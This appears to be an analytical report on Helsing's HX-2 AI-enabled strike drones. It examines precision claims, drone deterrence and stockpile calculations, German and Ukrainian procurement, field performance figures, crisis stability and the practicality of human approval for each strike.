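The drones also do not always replace artillery. Helsing was looking for ways to improve artillery fire when its Ukrainian partners told it that they needed strike drones with a range of 40 to 100 kilometres, beyond the reach of conventional guns. Without the drones, the army might not have attacked targets at that distance at all. The total harm to civilians could therefore rise even if each strike were more precise than a shell, because there would be more strikes.

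To prove Scherf's claim, researchers would need records of what the operator thought the target was, what it turned out to be, where the warhead hit and who was hurt. They would need the same records for artillery attacks on similar targets, equally close to civilians. The public figures for the HX-2 measure other things. Helsing's 99.9% figure is for finding the same target again, so if an operator mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, the drone would find the bus just as reliably. The Bundeswehr's Hot Strike campaign tested the drone under controlled conditions, which cannot show how many civilians it would harm in a war.

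Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) argue in *AI*, a report on the autonomous weapons industry for the organisation info.nodes, that claims about precision are designed to manage public concern. They note that defenders of AI weapons compare them with anti-personnel mines, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Almost any guided weapon would do better than a mine. They also discuss Lavender and Gospel, targeting systems that Israel has used in Gaza, and say that human review of AI targets often takes only seconds.

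Koch had long expected algorithms to make "surgical precision" possible, but the war in Ukraine surprised him. He concluded that designing the technology responsibly had become more urgent, not that armies should do without it.

### The musicians who left Spotify

In 2025 several bands, including Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Massive Attack, announced they were removing music from Spotify because its founder, Daniel Ek, had invested in Helsing. They did not want their work to help pay for weapons.

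Spotify replied that it and Helsing were separate companies. They are, but Ek's fortune comes largely from Spotify, so the musicians had reason to see a connection. In response to claims that its technology was being used in other wars, Helsing said that European countries had it only for deterrence and for defence against Russia in Ukraine.

That answers the factual claim, and it should matter to a musician who was worried about Gaza. It doesn't address the pacifist objection to democracies defending themselves with such weapons, or the objection to one rich investor having so much influence over which weapons Europe develops.

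### Private investors and state control

Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes how Helsing develops weapons before governments order them. Helsing's managers said in 2025 that companies like theirs spend 30% to 40% on research and development, compared with about 3% at traditional arms makers, and that investors carry the risk if a product fails. Scherf compared this approach to that of companies that started work on vaccines during the pandemic without waiting for state contracts.

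The comparison leaves out the regulator. A vaccine maker must submit trial results to an independent authority before it can sell its product. The EU's AI Act exempts exclusively military systems, so it does not provide a similar check on Helsing's weapons. Armed forces test what they buy, but they often keep the results secret.

The German antimilitarist research group IMI (2025) objects that start-ups such as Helsing help to shape the military strategies from which they profit. Scherf's career shows how close the defence ministry and its suppliers can be. He advised the ministry on procurement before he co-founded Helsing, which sells to it. That experience may also be why he understands what is wrong with procurement, so it does not discredit his proposals, but it is a good reason for parliament to get advice from people who have nothing to sell.

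Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why governments find such companies hard to control. A state needs private companies' expertise, and companies innovate faster when it leaves them alone. But they may then build things the state does not want or sell to its rivals. Strict rules reduce this danger but slow the companies down, so a government cannot maximize both control and innovation. Johansen and Kruck studied the United States, where policy has swung between the two, but they expect the same problem in other advanced democracies.

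Helsing's ethics workshops and sales guidelines are close to soft regulation, which relies on voluntary rules that the state does not enforce. Hard regulation would mean binding laws or contracts, with inspections and penalties. New owners or managers could loosen the guidelines. Reil said in 2025 that Helsing must stay independent and would never be sold to another company, though he did not rule out a stock market listing.

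If the aim is for democracies to control the ethical choices, elected governments have to make those choices and be able to enforce them. The German parliament, which must approve large arms purchases, could require a person to approve each attack, give inspectors access to the software and forbid Helsing to change the approval requirement without parliament's consent.

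## Mass-produced strike drones as deterrence

A state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, as nuclear powers do, or by making the attack look likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Helsing's founders favour denial. They want Europe to keep so many strike drones ready that Russia would not expect a land invasion to succeed.

Their argument starts from Russia's advantage in men and equipment. According to Ukrinform, Reil told journalists in July 2025 that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year, stores most of them and probably intends to use them somewhere other than Ukraine. NATO as a whole has more soldiers than Russia, so the argument is most convincing for the first days of a war in the Baltic states, before reinforcements arrive.

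Europe cannot easily catch up by building more tanks. Scherf pointed out that arms factories already work two or three shifts and that complicated hardware is hard to produce faster. He calls Helsing's combination of simple hardware and capable software "autonomous mass".

Such weapons deter only if an army has large numbers of them and can use them immediately. "Deterrence is only credible if you can move fast," Scherf said at the same press day. According to Resilience Media, allied tanks might need days or weeks to reach the front, but an army could launch a large drone attack very quickly.

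The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Drones are so effective there that soldiers cannot enter large stretches of the front line, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026). Russia has kept attacking anyway. Drones can evidently help a smaller army hold its ground, but it is less clear that they would have convinced Russia not to invade.

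Reil added a moral argument on the podcast 20VC in December 2024, saying it would be ethically problematic to send people against masses of autonomous systems. This is a good reason to give European soldiers drones of their own. But the argument would also apply to the Russian soldiers in an invasion force that met 100,000 HX-2s. Reil could reply that the Kremlin would be responsible for sending them, and that successful deterrence would spare soldiers on both sides.

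### The drone wall

In March 2025, just after Germany's upper house agreed to exempt defence spending from the country's debt limit, Scherf proposed a "drone wall" on NATO's eastern flank. It would consist of tens of thousands of strike drones, with satellites and probably reconnaissance drones to find their targets. IMI reports that he thought it could be ready within a year.

Scherf said the wall could replace minefields, because it would fight enemy forces but let NATO troops through. It would also leave fewer explosives in the ground after a war. But a minefield needs no operators or radio links, and it cannot attack anyone across the border.

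IMI saw the remark about NATO's own troops as a reason to doubt that the wall would be purely defensive. The remark is not strong evidence of aggressive plans, since any defender may need to counterattack. Russian commanders might still worry, because they could not tell from the drones alone whether NATO meant to stop an invasion or support an advance.

Reil told Bloomberg that 100,000 HX-2 drones would prevent a land invasion of Europe once and for all. Three months later, Helsing's figures implied that the German army alone might need more than that.

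### The stockpile calculation

At the July 2025 press day, Helsing's team said the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. It would need enough for 60 days, while industry increased production:

2,000 × 60 = 120,000 drones

The team also expected Russia to know where many of the stores were and to destroy 40% to 50% of the stock in the first hours. To have 120,000 drones left, the army would need to start with 200,000 if it lost 40% and 240,000 if it lost 50%. Resilience Media reports the team's own estimate as "nearer 200,000".

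The team said it had been briefed on these needs, but Resilience Media does not report by whom. The 2,000 systems a day would presumably include other companies' drones as well as the HX-2. Even so, the calculation helps gauge how close Europe is to the deterrent the founders describe.

In July 2025 Helsing was making just over 450 HX-2s a month. By February 2026 its second German factory was making 1,000 a month and could reach 1,600, according to *Helsing’s second German Resilience factory is live* (Biggs, 2026). Michael Schwekutsch, who heads Helsing's physical products, said the company was aiming for 100,000 a year, "and that's what's needed".

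The table shows how long each stock would take to build if every drone went to Germany and none to Ukraine. The costs use a price of about €17,500 per HX-2, which Asia Business Daily's *The 'Nameless Drone Factory'* takes from a New York Times report of July 2026.

| Stock | At 1,000 a month | At 1,600 a month | At 100,000 a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 10 years | 6.3 years | 1.2 years | €2.1 billion |
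| 200,000 | 16.7 years | 10.4 years | 2 years | €3.5 billion |
| 240,000 | 20 years | 12.5 years | 2.4 years | €4.2 billion |

Production is a bigger obstacle than money, since €4.2 billion is about 4% of what Germany plans to spend on defence in 2026. At 2,000 drones a day, the army would use 1,600 drones in less than a day, and Schwekutsch's target for a whole year would last 50 days. The 60-day stock is meant to give factories time to catch up, but they would have to make 60,000 drones a month.

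More factories would help, and Helsing plans one in West Virginia that should make more than 2,000 HX-2s a month, according to Taylor (2026) in *AI-enabled strike drones to be produced in West Virginia by Helsing*. But a company will not build 240,000 drones unless governments order them.

A smaller stock might still deter a limited attack. If Russia wanted to seize a border town before NATO could react, a few thousand drones might destroy enough vehicles to make the plan unattractive. The 60-day figure is for a long war, and the founders have not explained how much of it they think deterrence requires.

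### The German purchase

Germany's actual purchase is much smaller. The Bundeswehr ordered its first HX-2s for testing in 2025. On 25 February 2026 the parliamentary budget committee approved about €270 million for 4,300 of them, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Those 4,300 drones would last just over two days at the wartime rate in Helsing's calculation.

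This works out at about €63,000 per drone, more than three times the reported unit price. The contract presumably also covers items such as launchers, ground stations and training. At the same cost per drone, a stock of 240,000 would come to about €15 billion.

The defence ministry's original plan would have let Helsing's contract grow to €1.46 billion, DroneXL (2026) reports. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required the ministry to get its approval before buying more. The government can also cancel if the drones fail their qualification tests.

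Even the 4,300 drones are not yet a firm order. Parliament allows the Bundeswehr to buy drones for regular service only after they have qualified, so the Bundeswehr has so far placed firm orders only for those it needs for testing, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

The Bundeswehr successfully tested the HX-2 with live warheads at Meppen during the Hot Strike campaign of November 2026, an important step towards qualification. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office did not publish the number of shots or the success rate. The army expects its first deliveries before the end of 2026 and wants to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

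### Prices and deliveries to Ukraine

Helsing's orders from Ukraine are larger. The first was for 4,000 HF-1s, of which Helsing had delivered 1,950 by July 2025. In February 2025 the company announced another 6,000 drones, this time HX-2s.

Two months later Bloomberg published a critical investigation, which Militarnyi described in *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian officer, said the HF-1 cost €16,700, which he considered far too much for a plywood drone when a similar one cost no more than €2,200. Helsing's manufacturing partner had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800.

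Brünjes denied that the HF-1 cost as much as Karpiuk said but would not give the price. He said that the German and Ukrainian defence ministries had accepted Helsing's pricing, and that drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost. That would be good value, but a €2,200 drone might have destroyed the same equipment.

Ukrainian soldiers also told Bloomberg that cheaper drones had more effective software. Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, said the software had faults but worked really well, and that the drones could hit targets 75 kilometres away. Helsing said that criticism helped it improve the software, which it updated every week, and that some drones had hit their targets after losing the video link.

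Bloomberg's third criticism was that Helsing announced orders too early. Breaking Defense (2025) had reported that an undisclosed international donor would pay for the 6,000 HX-2s, but the German defence ministry had not yet committed the money when Bloomberg asked. Helsing answered that the drones were being tested in several European countries. Germany later paid for HX-2 deliveries, and by July 2026 Helsing said thousands of the drones had been deployed in Ukraine.

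Helsing has also tried to answer the complaint about prices with the HX-2. Scherf says the company designed it for mass production, to beat Russia's Lancet strike drone on both price and performance. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* adds that Helsing makes no profit on its deliveries to Ukraine.

### Performance at the front and in trials

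The HX-2's first front-line tests went badly. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that 25% of take-offs had succeeded in tests with Ukraine's 14th Brigade, according to an internal German defence ministry presentation. Problems with the catapult were one cause, according to BB.lv's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders.

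Helsing said it was not familiar with the presentation and disputed the high failure rate. A ministry spokeswoman told reporters that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to the Kyiv Post. Helsing (2026) said that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order the drone, and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more.

The newspaper Die Welt then reported on a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in only 5 of 14 cases, or 36%. The causes were mostly technical, including unstable video, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable estimate. If they were a random sample, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. Helsing told DW that the drone had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment.

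DW's reporter saw some of these problems when soldiers launched an HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed to start at first, and the crew later abandoned the flight because clouds made navigation difficult. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant, who shares a name with the officer who criticised the HF-1's price, said the HF-1 had also performed poorly at first but now hit more than half its targets in the area. He wanted to keep working with the HX-2.

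More recent figures are better, though most come from Helsing. In July 2026 Scherf told the New York Times that about 70% of Helsing's drones in Ukraine had completed their missions. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises a Ukrainian state media outlet's video in which soldiers of the country's 59th Brigade put the HX-2's hit rate at about 80%.

Demand in Ukraine has also grown because the HX-2 does not need the satellite internet service Starlink and can reach areas where other drones lose their connection, according to an industry source quoted in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). Helsing also reported a 100% strike rate in a three-week European trial in Portugal that autumn, with satellite navigation jammed and some targets moving.

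These percentages do not all measure the same thing. A drone that never leaves the catapult may not count as a miss, and a completed mission may not mean a destroyed target. The most useful figure for the stockpile calculation would be the number of drones an army uses up for each target it destroys. An army would need almost twice as many drones to score the same number of hits at a hit rate of 36% as at 70%.

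### Copies and countermeasures

Russia can study the HX-2 and build something similar. Wreckage has already appeared on a Telegram channel for Russian drone developers, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes*. Russia might learn from a wreck how the motors and sensors work, but it would not get Helsing's training data or simulator.

The founders can fairly answer that Russia already has the Lancet and would develop better drones whether or not Europe did. But copying also weakens their argument for using technology to make up for Russia's numbers, because numbers matter again if both sides have cheap, precise drones. IMI argues that this has happened in Ukraine, where it thinks mass and the supply of recruits ultimately decide the outcome despite the new technology.

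Russia could also develop cheap interceptors against the HX-2. Helsing now sells interceptors against jet-powered attack drones, so it expects defences to improve. A drone wall would therefore need constant renewal. Jamming changes so fast that drones stored for three years might need new radios as well as new software.

### Speed and crisis stability

A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by attacking first. Helsing's estimate of early losses suggests that a large drone stock could make a crisis less stable. Suppose Germany has 200,000 drones and expects to lose 40% of them in a Russian first strike. If it waits, it loses 80,000 drones, enough for 40 days of fighting. Russia would have a strong reason to hit the depots first, and Germany would have a reason to launch its drones before Russia attacked.

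Scherf's emphasis on speed adds to the danger. If Russian tanks gathered near Lithuania for an exercise, NATO governments would need time to find out whether an invasion was coming. A government with weapons ready within minutes could take longer to decide whether to use them, but it might feel forced to decide within minutes if it feared losing them.

Spreading the drones over many hidden stores would reduce this fear, because a first strike would achieve less. If Russia could destroy only 10% of the stock, Germany would need about 133,000 drones instead of 200,000. Helsing already spreads production over several sites, and its southern German factory is designed so that workers can remove the equipment within a day.

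The HX-2's range of about 100 kilometres limits its value as a deterrent. An army that wants to use the drones at once has to keep them fairly close to the front, where Russian missiles and drones can reach them. Storing them in western Germany would be safer but would delay their use. The founders' case would be stronger if they explained how they would balance fast use against the drones' survival.

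### Helsing's interest in the threat

Helsing benefits commercially from the danger it describes. When it launched the HX-2 in December 2024, it expected growing military tension to create demand for thousands of drones in Ukraine and along Russia's border, Bloomberg reported. At the press day, its team then presented a calculation that one country needed about 200,000 drones.

According to IMI, the drone wall entered German politics quickly. Scherf proposed it in late March 2025. About a week later, the sales chief of Quantum Systems, another drone company, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that such a wall could be ready within a year, and in early April the defence ministry announced that it would buy strike drones. This sequence shows how easily an industry proposal can set the terms of a debate, but it does not prove that Scherf changed the ministry's mind, since contracts of this kind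 take longer than two weeks to prepare.

The company's decision not to profit from deliveries to Ukraine is a partial answer. Helsing gives up money there but gains combat data and a reputation that help it sell to NATO countries. A better answer is that the case for a Russian threat does not depend on what Helsing says. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the budget committee whose party had long been wary of arming drones, told Defense News that Germany had to "adapt to the realities that exist in the world".

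As a seller of strike drones, Helsing could be right about the threat and still overestimate how many the Bundeswehr needs. The Bundeswehr should therefore calculate the number itself and publish as much of its reasoning as secrecy allows.

### Two thousand approvals a day

Human approval of every strike would be less difficult than it may seem at 2,000 drones a day. If an operator spent five minutes on each target, the decisions would take about 167 hours a day. Twenty-one operators working eight-hour shifts could manage that if the attacks were spread evenly.

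Suppose an armoured force invades and 1,000 drones each find a possible target within the same ten minutes. If each operator controls 40 drones, 25 operators have to make all the decisions, and each has 15 seconds per target. The army would need 100 operators to allow one minute per target and 500 to allow five.

An army could train 500 operators, but swarms are meant to reduce the number of soldiers it needs, and each person assigned to judge targets offsets part of that reduction. Launching drones also takes people. The crew DW watched near Pokrovsk needed four soldiers for a single HX-2.

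Deterrence adds to the pressure to stop requiring human approval for each strike. Drones that need approval depend on radio links, and Russian commanders would have less to fear from a drone wall they could stop by jamming those links. Brünjes's exception for full-scale war and Reil's idea of a human "on the loop" in mass deployments would both let drones attack without such approval.

Approving a whole group of targets at once would be safer for civilians if the group included only tanks in an evacuated border zone. But the software would still choose the individual targets, so Scherf's February 2026 assurance that no machine makes a decision for itself would no longer be true.

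IMI warns that frequent software updates could shift the balance between human control and autonomy without anyone being able to trace the change, and that a faulty update could affect tens of thousands of drones at once. The founders also face less public pressure to explain the limits they set. According to Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), Reil said in an August 2026 podcast that he was surprised journalists hardly asked him about killer robots and red lines any more.
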